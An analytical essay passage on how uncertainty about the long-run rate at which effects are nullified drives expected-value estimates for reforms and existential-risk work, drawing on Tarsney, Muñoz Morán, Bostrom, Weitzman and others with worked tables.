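Tarsney's worked example compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is a public health programme in poor countries, which Tarsney estimates would save about 333 lives, or 10,000 years of healthy life. Tarsney calls that amount one valon. The other is research on pandemics that might end civilisation. The research is the better choice if its expected value exceeds one valon.

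In the steady-state model, humanity stays in the Solar System and the value of its survival is the same every year:

EV = p·ve·∫ e^(−rt) dt, from 0 to tf

In the cubic-growth model, people also settle other stars:

EV = p·∫ [ve + vs·n(s·(t − tl))]·e^(−rt) dt, from 0 to tf

Here n(x) is the number of stars within x light years of Earth. Time runs from the year 3022 in both models. Tarsney chose most of the inputs to be unfavourable to longtermism.

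| Input | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Change in the chance that civilisation exists in 3022 | 2 × 10^(−14) |
| ve | Yearly value on Earth | 600,000 valons, or 6 billion years of healthy life |
| vs | Yearly value per settled star | 30,000 valons, or 300 million people |
| s | Speed of settlement | A tenth of the speed of light |
| tl | Start of settlement | The year 3022 |
| tf | End of the calculation | 500 million years (steady state) or 10^14 years (cubic growth) |

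The function n also needs the density of stars. Tarsney uses 2.2 × 10^(−5) stars per cubic light year out to 130,000 light years, which covers the Milky Way, and 2.9 × 10^(−10) beyond that, the average for the surrounding supercluster of galaxies. The results, in valons, are:

| Nullification rate r | Steady state | Cubic growth | Time by which 99% of the cubic-growth value has arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
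| 1 in 100 | 0.0000012 | 0.00000123 | 542 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.000012 | 0.000344 | 10,000 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.00012 | 3.32 | 100,000 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.0012 | 33,200 | 1 million years |
| 1 in a million | 0.012 | 47.4 million | 5.6 million years |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.12 | 1.15 billion | 83 million years |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.19 | 449 billion | 1 billion years |
| 1 in a billion | 4.72 | 4.37 × 10^15 | 10 billion years |

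Two of Tarsney's cubic-growth figures have discrepancies. At a rate of one in 10 million, his table gives 1.45 billion, but the formula gives 1.15 billion. At a rate of one in 100 million, a later passage gives a figure about ten times higher than the table's, but a recalculation matches the table.

As the rate r falls from one in 100 to one in 100 million, the steady-state value rises about a millionfold and the cubic-growth value rises by more than 17 orders of magnitude. Tarsney considers r the most consequential input, but p and vs can change the result almost as much. Setting p to 1 would raise the cubic-growth value by nearly 14 orders of magnitude. Tarsney's alternative estimate for vs, which assumes that people surround each star with computers running happy simulated minds, would raise it by more than 15, except at the highest values of r. Delaying the start of settlement by 500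 years barely changes the result.

The cubic-growth column follows the 1/r⁴ rule only at some rates. When the rate is about one in 100, a nullifying event usually comes before people have settled many stars, so nearly all the value is on Earth and the 1/r rule applies. Between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000, each tenfold cut in the rate multiplies the value by roughly 10,000, as the derivation predicts. But after 1.3 million years, settlers reach the edge of the Milky Way and find very few stars beyond it, so cutting the rate from one in a million to one in 10 million raises the value only 24-fold. The 1/r⁴ rule applies again at still lower rates, where most of the value comes from other galaxies, until the rate is so low that the end date affects the result.

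Value therefore does not scale as 1/r⁴ over much of the range of r1 that matters. Anyone who includes growth in a model of the transition should calculate each row separately and have a reason to expect growth to continue for as long as the effect lasts.

The pandemic research beats the health programme if r is below 0.000135 a year with cubic growth, or below about 0.000000012 with a steady state. Tarsney considers the first threshold within the range of reasonable speculation, and the second extremely demanding for a civilisation confined to one star system. The yearly chance that another intelligent species evolves on Earth might alone exceed the second threshold. A rate of 0.01% a year, which was a reasonable middle value for catastrophes after the transition, is just below the first threshold but more than 8,000 times the second. At that rate, the pandemic research beats the health programme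 only if people eventually settle the stars.

The thresholds also respond very differently to the other inputs. If p were 10,000 times higher, which Tarsney would not find unreasonable, the steady-state threshold would also rise 10,000-fold, to 0.00012. The cubic-growth threshold would rise only about tenfold, to 0.0014, because value depends so steeply on r that a small change in the rate offsets a large change in p. The two models would then disagree by a factor of about twelve instead of 11,000. So although growth makes the value much more sensitive to r, it makes the break-even rate less sensitive to everything else. (Tarsney goes on to spread probability over several values of r instead of choosing one, which makes the low rates dominate.)

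### How a short horizon hid a hundredfold difference

Muñoz Morán models the risk of human extinction, which is narrower than nullification. In the earlier example, the yearly risk is 0.2229% for a century and 0.01% after that, and an action that halves the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of the world at its present value. The later rate was chosen "for no particular reason", so it is a natural choice to vary.

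The calculation is easy to repeat. Halving the risk for five years raises the chance of being alive at every later date by 0.56% of what it would have been. The action is therefore worth about 0.56% of the expected number of years still to come after those five, and the later rate largely determines that number. These are the results with other later rates, both for the original horizon of 10,000 years and for an unlimited one:

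| Yearly extinction risk after the first century | Value over 10,000 years | Value with no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2229% (no fall) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.01% | 28.6 | 45 |
| 0.0001%, or 1 in a million | 45 | 4,480 |
| 1 in 100 million | 45 | 448,000 |

Only the 28.6 figure is Muñoz Morán's own. Over 10,000 years, lowering the later rate from 0.01% to one in a million raises the value by about half. With no time limit, the same change raises it a hundredfold. Someone who ran only the 10,000-year test could conclude that the result was fairly robust to the later rate, but would be badly wrong about a future that might last longer.

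The default of 0.01% drew criticism on these grounds. In *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the report, a commenter points out that a rate of 0.01% a year gives a chance of about 10^(−43) of surviving another million years, which they think amounts to assuming that a long-lived technological civilisation is impossible. Another commenter cites the researcher Carl Shulman's guess that the long-run rate is one in a million per century, the rate in the last row of the table. Muñoz Morán replies that 0.01% looks less pessimistic over a single century, since it implies a 99% chance of getting through it, and that users of the model should not anchor on the defaults.

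People find it hard to judge a yearly rate of 0.01% because it implies a very high chance of survival over a human lifetime and almost none over a geological period. Before settling on a value of r1, an analyst should work out the chance of survival it implies over a century, a millennium and a million years, and check whether all three are believable.

Muñoz Morán's main results combine several patterns of risk with several patterns of growth, for an action that removes 0.01% of the existing risk for five years. In the cubic case, yearly value grows with the cube of time and reaches eight times today's level about a century from now. In the logistic case, yearly value grows slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off at a cap.

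| Pattern of extinction risk | Constant value | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.000498 | 0.337 | 180 |
| One dangerous period, then low | 0.00887 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two dangerous periods, otherwise low | 0.00728 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Gradual decline | 0.000522 | 0.558 | 203 |

An analyst can't vary r1 and growth separately and then multiply the results. Starting from constant risk and constant value, a fall in risk alone multiplies the action's value by 18, and cubic growth alone multiplies it by about 680. The product of these effects is about 12,000, but the two changes together multiply the value by 110 million, because cubic growth produces most of its value in later ages that a high risk would prevent anyone from reaching.

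Which type of growth is worth more also depends on the risk. If risk stays high, logistic growth is worth over 500 times as much as cubic growth, because its rapid growth starts sooner. If risk falls, cubic growth is worth six times as much as logistic growth, because it never levels off.

Once the danger has passed, cubic growth makes the action worth about 6.2 million times as much as constant value. Muñoz Morán's summary puts the ratio at 11 million, which the table does not support. The summary also puts the loss of value from a second dangerous period at about 25%, but the entries above imply 18–19%. Either loss is small compared with the effect of the later rate. A second dangerous period can raise the value of an action that keeps working for 2,000 years, from 0.312 to 0.382 with constant value, because the action then reduces the risk in both periods.

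These calculations stop after 120,000 years, which is long enough to include nearly all the value when the later risk, r1, is 0.01%, even with cubic growth. The limit has to change whenever r1 does, because lowering r1 to one in a million with the same limit would leave out more than 99.999% of the value in the cubic case.

The model's hazard is extinction, so it omits the chance that somebody else would have taken the same action a few years later, which Muñoz Morán leaves to future work. An extinction rate from this literature can therefore be used for c, the part of r1 due to catastrophes, but not for all of r1.

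### When the value moves but the decision does not

Bostrom's model of the timing of superintelligence uses an individual's yearly chance of dying as its hazard. The model is useful here because it calculates a decision threshold, the highest risk of universal death at which launching immediately is still better for people alive today than never launching.

Without discounting, that threshold is 1 − m1/m0, where m0 and m1 are the death rates before and after a successful launch. Bostrom also considers people who discount later years of their lives at 3% a year. The last column gives the threshold with this rate added to both death rates. The undiscounted figures for 60 and 1,400 years are Bostrom's, and the rest extend the calculation.

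| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Highest acceptable risk, no discounting | Highest acceptable risk, 3% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 15% |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 44% |
| 14,000 years | 99.7% | 45% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 45% |

Raising life expectancy from 60 years to 1,400 changes the answer for most people, because it raises the highest acceptable risk of universal death from 33% to 97%. Many people might put the risk above 33%, but few would put it above 97%. A further tenfold increase, to 14,000 years, hardly affects the decision, because those who accepted the launch at 1,400 years would still accept it and almost nobody else would have reason to reconsider.

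The same thing can happen with a reform. If the cage ban is already clearly worth funding at an r1 of one in 100,000, lowering r1 to one in ten million raises its calculated value a hundredfold without changing what the funder should do. A sensitivity test should therefore report the range of values and, as Tarsney does, the rate at which the decision changes, so that people can see whether their disagreement about r1 affects the choice.

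The last column also shows how discounting limits the influence of a low death rate. If people discount at 3% a year, even an endless life is worth only as much as 33 undiscounted years. In the model of an intervention, a discount rate ρ changes the value of a surviving effect from q·v1/r1 to q·v1/(r1 + ρ), so lowering r1 makes little difference once it is well below ρ. With a discount rate of 0.1%, the later value of the cage ban in the middle case could not exceed 1.8 units, however low r1 was. Discounting strongly stabilises the answer, but it does so by assuming that well-being in the distant future hardly counts, so an analyst who thinks that a person's welfare matters equally whenever they live cannot use it.

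Bostrom also lets the death rate change shortly before the launch, when AI is already powerful but nobody has fully deployed it. The rate might rise, for instance because AI makes biological weapons easier to produce, or fall because of a medical breakthrough. If people expected the rate of age-related decline to drop by 90% within five years, they would lose less by waiting fifty years for safer AI than by waiting ten years at today's death rate. But in Bostrom's calculations, doubling the death rate changes the best length of a pause only modestly.

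Something similar could happen to r0 in the last years before the transition, as laws and institutions come under strain. If r0 rose from 1% to 10% for the last two of the ten years, the share of the cage ban's effect that survived to the transition would fall from 90% to 76%. The ban's later value would fall by 16%, a small change compared with the effect of moving r1 one step in the first table.

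### Changing the shape of the hazard

All the tests so far change the numbers in a model but keep its form. Sepulveda-Jimenez (2026) tests the form itself, on the question of how likely human civilisation is to suffer a collapse from which it can't recover within 1,000 years. This hazard is broader than extinction but leaves out repeal and later passage.

Sepulveda-Jimenez compares three structures: a time of perils; a Markov chain, in which civilisation moves at random between stages and faces competing dangers; and a model in which the hazard depends on how technological capability and governance develop. Sepulveda-Jimenez starts with a prior distribution for the rates that takes account of how long humanity has survived natural dangers, then updates it on the forecasts of extinction by 2100 from the same tournament that Clancy used.

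The median estimate of the chance of collapse ranges from about 1% to about 49%, depending on the model's structure and on whether AI alignment has succeeded. This range is wider than the uncertainty within any one model, and Sepulveda-Jimenez attributes almost all of it to the choice of structure. The forecasts do little to narrow the range because they are about extinction, and the modeller has to decide how they relate to collapse. When Sepulveda-Jimenez treats that relationship as an unknown quantity, the data barely shift its estimate from the prior.

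A 1% chance over 1,000 years is equivalent to a constant yearly rate of about one in 100,000, and a 49% chance to about one in 1,500. If r1 consisted only of this rate, the cage ban's total value in the middle case would be 190 units at the lower rate and 12 at the higher. With purely cubic growth, the later value would be about 20 million times as large at the lower rate as at the higher.

Even this conversion hides part of the problem, because two worlds can have the same chance of collapse over the first 1,000 years and very different risks afterwards. Suppose one world faces a constant risk that adds up to 49% over a millennium, and another faces nearly all of that 49% in the first century and then a risk of one in a million a year. The first world lasts about 1,500 years on average and the second about 510,000. An accurate forecast of the chance of collapse by the year 3000 would be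 the same for both. Forecasts about this century are even less informative.

A gradual decline needs its own test, since its speed matters as well as where it ends. Muñoz Morán represents it by a rate that starts high and falls exponentially towards a floor. If the excess over the floor starts at h and shrinks by a fraction λ of itself each year, the whole decline multiplies the chance of survival by e^(−h/λ). For the cage ban, let the post-transition rate start at about 1% a year and fall towards one in a million:

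| Time for the excess rate to halve | Share of the effect that survives the decline | Total value of the cage ban |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate fall | 100% | 1,820 |
| 35 years | 61% | 1,110 |
| 139 years | 14% | 254 |
| 693 years | 0.005% | 10 |

All four rows end at the same rate, yet the last is worth hardly more than a constant 1% rate. This is probably also why gradual decline raises the action's value by only 5% over constant risk in Muñoz Morán's table when yearly value is constant. Anyone who argues for a low r1 because dangers will eventually subside therefore also has to argue that they will subside within a century or so. That is possible after an AI transition that speeds up both research and safety work.

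Another way to test the structure is to list everything a low rate depends on. In *Charting the precipice*, David Bernard of Rethink Priorities does this for the view that aligned AI will end the time of perils and so make work on existential risk overwhelmingly valuable. The hazard is existential catastrophe, which includes extinction and any permanent loss of humanity's potential. Bernard finds 18 premises that the view may need, including some about how dangerous AI is now, how good the future will be, and whether value adds up across lives.

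Five of the premises directly concern the post-transition rate. Aligned AI must be able to deal with the other existential risks, prevent anyone from deploying misaligned AI later, and stay aligned indefinitely. No bad actor can ever gain control of it, and no unforeseen danger can prove fatal.

In Bernard's illustration, each of the 18 premises is 75% likely and independent of the others, so the chance that all are true is 0.56%. For the five premises about the later rate, the same calculation gives 24%, or 59% if each is 90% likely. These figures are probably too low because, as Bernard recognises, many of the premises are likely to be true or false together. For example, an AI that can prevent engineered pandemics is also more likely to be able to stop a hostile AI. Some premises may also be unnecessary, and Bernard does not defend any particular probabilities.

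Multiplying probabilities also treats each premise as either true or false, when a premise that fails might add a large risk or a tiny one. For a sensitivity test, it is more useful to turn each premise into a yearly failure rate and add the rates. Suppose, purely for illustration, that aligned AI drifts from its goals at a rate of one in ten million a year, a hostile group gains control of it at one in 10,000, and unforeseen dangers strike at one in 100,000. The total is about one in 9,000. Removing the risk of drift would lower the total by 0.1%. Cutting the risk from hostile groups tenfold would lower it to about one in 50,000. If nothing else could nullify the cage ban, its value in the middle case would then rise from 26 units to about 100, the same as without AI.

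## Averaging over uncertainty about the post-transition rate

If the decision depends on the post-transition rate, r1, an analyst has to combine the intervention's values calculated at each plausible rate. Averaging the rates first and putting that average into the formula can underestimate the later value by a factor of thousands, because a surviving effect is worth q·v1/r1, and the average of 1/r1 can be much larger than 1 divided by the average r1.

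### Averaging lifetimes instead of rates

Suppose r1 is equally likely to be 1% a year or one in a million a year. A surviving effect lasts 100 years on average in the first case and a million years in the second, so its expected life is about 500,000 years. The average rate is 0.5% a year, which implies an expected life of only 200 years.

The same thing happens with the six rates used to test the cage ban, which ran from 1% to one in ten million. If all six are equally likely, the ban's expected value in the middle case (q = 0.002) is about 3,360 units, and 90% of that comes from the lowest rate. If the rate were instead fixed at the average of the six, 0.19%, the ban would be worth 10.5 units.

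Each possible rate contributes to the average in proportion to its probability divided by the rate, so a rate ten times lower contributes as much with a tenth of the probability. If r1 were certain to be 0.1%, the ban would be worth 1.8 units after the transition, whereas a 1% chance that r1 is 0.0001% contributes 18 units on its own.

Economists first met this problem with interest rates. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, asked how to value a payoff centuries away when the future interest rate is unknown. He proposed averaging the discount factors, e^(−rt), across the possible scenarios. As t grows, the factors in the high-rate scenarios become negligible compared with the factor in the lowest-rate scenario, so the effective rate falls towards the lowest possible rate. In one thought experiment, the rate is known until a date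 T and is an unknown constant afterwards, so the effective rate stays level until T and then declines. This matches the model of the transition, with interest rates in place of nullification rates, except that it has no jump.

Another economist, Christian Gollier, reached the opposite conclusion by comparing costs and benefits at the future date instead of today, which means averaging e^(rt), where the highest rate dominates. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the effective rate over 200 years is 1.35% by Weitzman's method and 4.65% by Gollier's. In *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates are Uncertain?*, Gollier and Weitzman (2009) concede that both arguments had been heuristic. They show that the two methods agree once the calculation allows for how much people value extra consumption in each scenario, and that the resulting effective rate declines towards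 the lowest possible rate as the time horizon lengthens.

The puzzle does not arise for nullification rates, because e^(−r1·t) is the probability that an effect survives for t years, and averaging that probability over the possible rates is ordinary probability theory. Gollier's method is plausible for money because people can invest money at compound interest, which they can't do with a law.

### Why an unknown constant rate behaves like a falling one

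Tarsney notes in a footnote that uncertainty about a constant nullification rate makes it behave like a rate that falls over time. A long period without a nullifying event is evidence that the rate is low, so the effective rate falls. The table shows this for the even chance of 1% or one in a million:

| Years after the transition | Chance that the effect still exists | Chance that r1 is 1%, if it does | Effective yearly rate |
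|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 68% | 27% | 0.27% |
| 500 | 50% | 0.7% | 0.007% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.005% | 0.00015% |

In *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) applies the same mathematics to the tendency of things that have lasted a long time, such as books in print, to keep lasting. If we observe a radioactive isotope of unknown half-life, each year without a decay lowers our estimate of its decay rate, even though the rate itself stays the same.

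Data pooled from many cases can mislead in a similar way. AI agents' success rates fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would imply, and some researchers concluded from this that an agent's risk of failure declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same curve even if the hazard were constant within each task.

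Combining a distribution over constant rates with a rate that declines over time therefore risks double-counting. The declining rate needs its own justification, such as safety spending that grows with income. If the only reason for it is that institutions that have lasted tend to keep lasting, the distribution may already account for that tendency.

### The lognormal case

The average depends on how probability is distributed across the range of rates, as well as on the range itself. Suppose r1 lies between 1% and one in ten million. If every rate in that range is equally likely, a surviving effect lasts about 1,150 years on average. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, it lasts about 869,000 years. The cage ban's later value is 2.1 units in the first case and about 1,570 in the second. A uniform distribution puts a 99% chance on rates above 0.01%, so it is less neutral than it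 may look.

Ord shows that if the rate is uniformly distributed down to zero, the expected lifetime is infinite. He warns that such averages depend on lifetimes far longer than any in the data, and that some unmodelled event might rule those lifetimes out.

For an input whose order of magnitude is uncertain, a natural choice is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the rate follows a bell curve. Write m for the median rate and σ for the standard deviation of its natural logarithm. Then 1/r1 is also lognormal, with median 1/m and the same σ, and its average is

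(1/m)·e^(σ²/2)

A standard deviation of one order of magnitude means that σ is the natural logarithm of 10, or 2.303, so the average lifetime is e^2.65, or about 14, times the lifetime at the median rate. With two orders of magnitude, σ doubles, the exponent quadruples and the multiplier is about 40,000. The table applies this to the cage ban with a median r1 of 0.01%, no limit on the horizon and a constant yearly value:

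| Standard deviation of r1 | Multiplier on the later value | Total value of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| None (r1 is known) | 1 | 28 |
| Half an order of magnitude | 1.9 | 45 |
| One order | 14 | 266 |
| One and a half orders | 389 | 7,060 |
| Two orders | 40,300 | 729,000 |

An uncertainty of two orders of magnitude is reasonable. It gives r1 a two-thirds chance of being between one in a million and 1% a year, and published arguments support values across that whole range. But the last row depends on rates far below that range. Weighting each rate by 1/r1 moves the centre of the bell curve down by σ², which is 9.2 orders of magnitude here. Half of the later value therefore comes from rates below one in 16 trillion a year, which have a combined probability of about two in a million.

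Few people who chose this distribution would have intended it to cover rates that low. If the analyst stops counting 500 million years after the transition, in line with Tarsney's steady-state model, the multiplier falls from 40,300 to about 830 and the total value falls to about 15,000. A limit of a million years reduces the multiplier to 20. With one order of magnitude of uncertainty, the 500-million-year limit removes less than 1% of the later value.

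Computer simulation can miss the problem. Rethink Priorities built a cost-effectiveness model that draws 150,000 random samples of its inputs. For work on existential risk with a long future, the model's estimates of expected value switched between positive and negative from one run to the next, and stabilised only after billions of samples. In the two-order case above, 150,000 draws would usually include none of the rates that account for half the value. Using the formula, or deliberately sampling the low rates, is safer.

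### Why growth makes the cut-off decisive

If yearly value grows with the cube of time, the total value of a surviving effect is proportional to 1/r1⁴. Raising a lognormal variable to the fourth power multiplies σ by four, so the multiplier becomes e^(8σ²). With one order of magnitude of uncertainty, the multiplier is about 2.6 × 10^18 instead of 14, and half of it comes from rates with a combined probability of around two in 10^20.

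To limit this, an analyst might rule out rates below some minimum and share their probability among the rest. The table shows the multiplier for several minimum rates, with a median of 0.01% and one order of magnitude of uncertainty:

| Lowest rate allowed | Multiplier, constant value | Multiplier, cubic growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million a year | 5.5 | 750,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10.7 | 700 million |
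| 1 in 100 million | 13.5 | 250 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 14.1 | 34 trillion |
| No minimum | 14.2 | 2.6 × 10^18 |

With constant value, the multiplier levels off near 14 as the minimum is lowered. With cubic growth, each tenfold reduction in the minimum raises the multiplier at least a hundredfold, so the result depends mostly on the minimum the analyst chose. The choice of a time limit has a similar effect, because when a rate is so low that nullification is unlikely before the limit, doubling the limit multiplies the value by 16.

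In *Additive Damages, Fat-Tailed Climate Dynamics, and Uncertain Discounting*, Weitzman (2011) found the same difficulty in the economics of climate change. He combined a small chance of extreme warming with a discount rate that might be close to zero, and the expected damage grew without limit as the horizon lengthened. A horizon of 200 years or a minimum discount rate of 0.1% makes the total finite, but in his view it would still be uncomfortably large and would depend on a cutoff that nobody could properly justify.

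*The Unexpected Value of the Future* (Wilkinson 2026) describes a future whose expected value is undefined rather than infinite. Life spreads into clusters so far apart that the expansion of the universe eventually prevents a disaster in one from reaching another. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and an average year in a cluster may be good or bad. Extremely good and extremely bad totals are then both likely enough that the positive and negative contributions to the expected value are each infinite, and they have no meaningful sum. If there is any nonzero chance that the future is like this, no option has a defined expected value.

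One response is to adopt a theory that treats risky options differently from expected value theory. Wilkinson instead favours a stronger version of expected value theory that can still rank such options. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) offers a related method that assigns different infinite values to sums that ordinary mathematics treats alike. Most analysts will set a finite horizon. With cubic growth, they should report results for at least two horizons, since the choice of horizon may affect the result more than everything known about the intervention.

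### Modelling q and r1 together

So far q has been fixed while r1 varies, but the two are probably related, because a regime that can prevent further change can also discard the laws it inherited. A world without such a regime is likely to keep more of its old laws but also to continue changing them. If so, a low r1 tends to come with a low q.

Take two equally likely scenarios, with invented values:

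| Scenario | q | r1 | q/r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock-in | 0.01 | One in a million | 10,000 |
| Open world | 0.5 | 1% | 50 |

The correct average of q/r1 is about 5,000. An analyst who treats q and r1 as independent multiplies the average q, 0.255, by the average of 1/r1, about 500,000, and gets 127,500. This is 25 times too high because assuming independence implies a one-in-four chance that half of all effects survive the transition and then last a million years. Neither scenario contains that combination, yet it accounts for 98% of the total. Dividing the average q by the average r1 gives 51, which is a hundred times too low.

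Lock-in could instead have the higher q, for example if the people who set up a permanent order begin by copying the existing legal code into it. Swapping the two values of q in the table raises the correct average to 250,000, and assuming independence then underestimates it by half. An analyst should therefore describe the scenarios first and choose q, r1 and v1 within each. Weitzman's 1998 result similarly assumes that the size of the payoff is unrelated to which interest rate turns out to apply.

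Rethink Priorities draws its inputs independently and lists this as a limitation that could reverse its conclusions. For example, if projects that backfire are more common in futures where humanity spreads quickly through space, work on existential risk might have a massively negative expected value.

The sign of q in the lock-in scenario matters most. If q is −0.001 there instead of 0.01, the average q is still about 0.25, but the average of q/r1 is −475. A reform that usually helps can therefore be harmful in expectation if it makes things slightly worse in the lock-in scenario, where nobody can correct the mistake.

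### Tarsney's minimum-confidence method

For each important input, Tarsney chose a value favourable to longtermism and a minimum probability that any reasonable person should give to values at least that favourable. This fixes only one point of each distribution. He decided against giving every uncertain input a full distribution because the answer would depend on the tails, which he could only guess.

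He sets the minimum chance that humanity eventually settles other stars at one in 1,000. If it does, he assigns minimum chances of one in 1,000 that the nullification rate is one in a million or lower, one in 100 that settlement proceeds at 80% of the speed of light or faster, and one in a million that stars are surrounded by computers running happy simulated minds. He assigns the remaining probability to an Earth-bound future with a nullification rate of one in 1,000. The table shows the resulting minimum value of spending $1 million on preventing extinction, in valons, where one valon is the value of spending $1 million on public health.

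| Favourable assumptions, in addition to settling other stars | Joint probability | Minimum value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^(−3) | 0.0000123 |
| Low nullification rate | 10^(−6) | 47.4 |
| Fast settlement | 10^(−5) | 0.0000138 |
| Simulated minds | 10^(−9) | 1,110 |
| Low rate and fast settlement | 10^(−8) | 48 |
| Low rate and simulated minds | 10^(−12) | 158 billion |
| Fast settlement and simulated minds | 10^(−11) | 6,760 |
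| All three | 10^(−14) | 160 billion |

A one-in-a-million chance of settling the stars with a low nullification rate is enough to make preventing extinction the better choice. Tarsney admits that the choice of minimum probabilities is subjective. One reviewer suggested that the chances of fast settlement and of simulated minds might be as low as 10^(−1000), which Tarsney considers overconfident.

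The method also works for r1. In the middle case, if someone gives at least a 10% chance to r1 being one in a million or lower, and q is at least 0.002 in those worlds and not negative in the others, they must value the cage ban's later effects at 181 units or more.

Friedman and colleagues object that Tarsney's method is biased upward because it includes enormously good futures but leaves out equally large bad ones, in which people take factory farming to other planets or fill computers with suffering minds. Tarsney deals with this in a footnote by assuming that settled stars have a non-negative expected value in all cases less favourable than the simulated-minds scenario. Friedman and colleagues reply that even a tiny chance of suffering on that scale would make this assumption false. They put the threshold at 10^(−14) times the chance of an ordinary good future, although their figures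 imply 10^(−16).

They are right that the figures in the table are not true minimums. Even the 47.4 in the second row, which doesn't rely on simulated minds, depends on valuing each settled star at 30,000 valons a year. If huge bad futures were more likely than huge good ones by just 3 in 10^16, they would cancel out that value.

Bad futures on that scale would reverse the conclusion only if they were at least about as likely as the good ones, in which case preventing extinction would do harm in expectation. If they are half as likely, the last row falls from 160 billion to about 80 billion, which makes no difference to the decision. Friedman and colleagues think the good futures probably outweigh the bad, and say their objection does not change the paper's outcome. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that these are lower bounds, but it does not show that Tarsney gave too much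 weight to low nullification rates, since a low rate magnifies an action's effects whether they are good or bad.

### Tiny chances of vast payoffs

Many people accept each step of this reasoning but distrust the result because it makes the choice depend on extremely unlikely possibilities, which philosophers call fanaticism. In Tarsney's example, the grant has only a 2 × 10^(−14) chance of saving civilisation, and its advantage over public health may also depend on several unlikely assumptions about the future. He suggests the joint probability could be 10^(−18) or less, although someone more optimistic about the grant and about space settlement might put it above 10^(−8).

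Friedman and colleagues compare this to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and promises an astronomical reward by supernatural means. However unlikely the promise, the stranger can name a reward large enough that paying has the higher expected value. Someone who always maximises expected value should therefore worry about such strangers far more than about settling the stars. Since Tarsney's calculation leaves them out, Friedman and colleagues argue that it allows fanaticism only up to an unspecified point. They also quote the blogger Scott Alexander, who doubts that anyone can reliably calculate a chance as small as one in a million.

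One simple remedy is to ignore possibilities below some probability threshold. Weitzman rejects this for climate disasters, because an unlikely possibility can still matter unless its probability multiplied by the damage is also small.

A threshold also treats large and small projects inconsistently. Tarsney assumes that a grant's chance of success is proportional to its size, so a $1 billion grant is a thousand times as likely to succeed as a $1 million grant. A threshold between those two probabilities would allow the large grant but rule out each of the thousand small grants that could have funded the same work.

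In correspondence with Friedman and colleagues, Tarsney offered a less arbitrary limit. He thinks ethics strictly requires only that people avoid stochastically dominated options. One option dominates another if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some. People are very uncertain how much value the world will contain whatever they do, and this uncertainty can make an option with a small chance of a huge benefit dominate a safer one. They must then act much as if they were maximising expected value, unless the chances are too small. Tarsney considers the choice between extinction prevention and public health borderline by this standard, and thinks extinction prevention probably wins.

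This seems better than a fixed threshold, but it is hard to apply to a cage ban because the analyst would have to estimate the uncertainty about everything else in the world. It also doesn't help when the probabilities are themselves guesses. When the choice of distribution determines the chance that r1 is below one in a billion, the analyst needs to know how much that choice affects the ranking.

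### Removing the lowest rates

A simple way to find out is to remove the lowest 1% of r1 values, share their probability among the rest and recalculate, then do the same for the lowest 10%. Suppose the cage ban competes with a programme that is certain to be worth 100 units, and the median r1 is 0.01%. With constant yearly value and no time limit, the ban is worth:

| Uncertainty about r1 | All rates | Lowest 1% removed | Lowest 10% removed |
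|---|---|---|---|
| One order of magnitude | 266 | 141 | 53 |
| Two orders | 729,000 | 8,360 | 369 |

With one order of magnitude of uncertainty, the ban still wins if the lowest 1% of rates are removed, but loses if the lowest 10% are. Its advantage therefore depends on roughly the most stable tenth of possible futures. With two orders, the ban wins in every case, although its value falls about 2,000-fold. It still wins because the wider distribution contains rates below one in a million even after losing its lowest tenth, so the result is only as reliable as the choice of two orders instead of one. Under cubic growth with one order of uncertainty, removing the lowest 1% of rates reduces the multiplier on the later value from 2.6 × 10^18 to about 8 million, and removing the lowest 10% reduces it to about 3,200.

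A conclusion that depends on a low rate can pass this check if the low rate is likely enough. In the lock-in and open-world example, the low rate has a 50% probability, so removing the lowest 1% of r1 values only reduces the average q/r1 from 5,025 to 4,975. If lock-in had a 0.5% probability, removing the lowest 1% would eliminate the lock-in case.

Tarsney proposes a broader test, which removes the best and worst outcomes of each option instead of the lowest rates. The analyst finds the smallest share of outcomes, μ, that must be removed from each end to change the choice, and 1 − 2μ measures how much the choice depends on extreme possibilities. For the cage ban, this test mixes the reform's small chance of getting through with the small chance that r1 is very low. If the ban can only help, it has a 0.18% chance of making any difference after the transition, so removing the best 1% of outcomes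 eliminates all its later value even when r1 is known exactly. Removing low values of r1 leaves q unchanged, so it shows whether the ranking depends on an unlikely degree of stability or only on the reform's small chance of getting through.

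## Comparing interventions and checking a finished model

A funder who has valued one reform still has to compare it with other uses of the same money. The post-transition rate, r1, strongly affects the value of some projects and has no effect on others, so it can also change how they rank.

### Three projects at a common rate

Suppose that three projects cost the same and that the transition is ten years away. All the figures are invented for illustration.

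The health programme does 10 units of good a year at the start. Its benefits fade at 10% a year and none outlast the transition, so q is zero. The programme is worth 10·(1 − e^(−1))/0.1, or about 63 units, whatever r1 is.

The institutional reform has the same inputs as the earlier ten-year example, with one unit of value a year, r0 at 1% and q at 0.05. Its total value is 9.5 + 0.045/r1.

The transition project does no good until the transition. It then raises the chance of the good attractor by a tenth of a percentage point, for instance because AI developers are using safeguards that the project paid for. If reaching the good attractor is worth an extra 1 unit a year from then on, the project is worth 0.001/r1.

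| Post-transition rate r1 | Health programme | Institutional reform | Transition project | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% a year | 63 | 14 | 0.1 | Health programme |
| 0.01% | 63 | 462 | 10 | Reform |
| 1 in a million | 63 | about 45,000 | 1,000 | Reform |

The reform overtakes the health programme when r1 is below 0.084% a year, or about one in 1,200. The transition project does so only when r1 is below one in 63,000.

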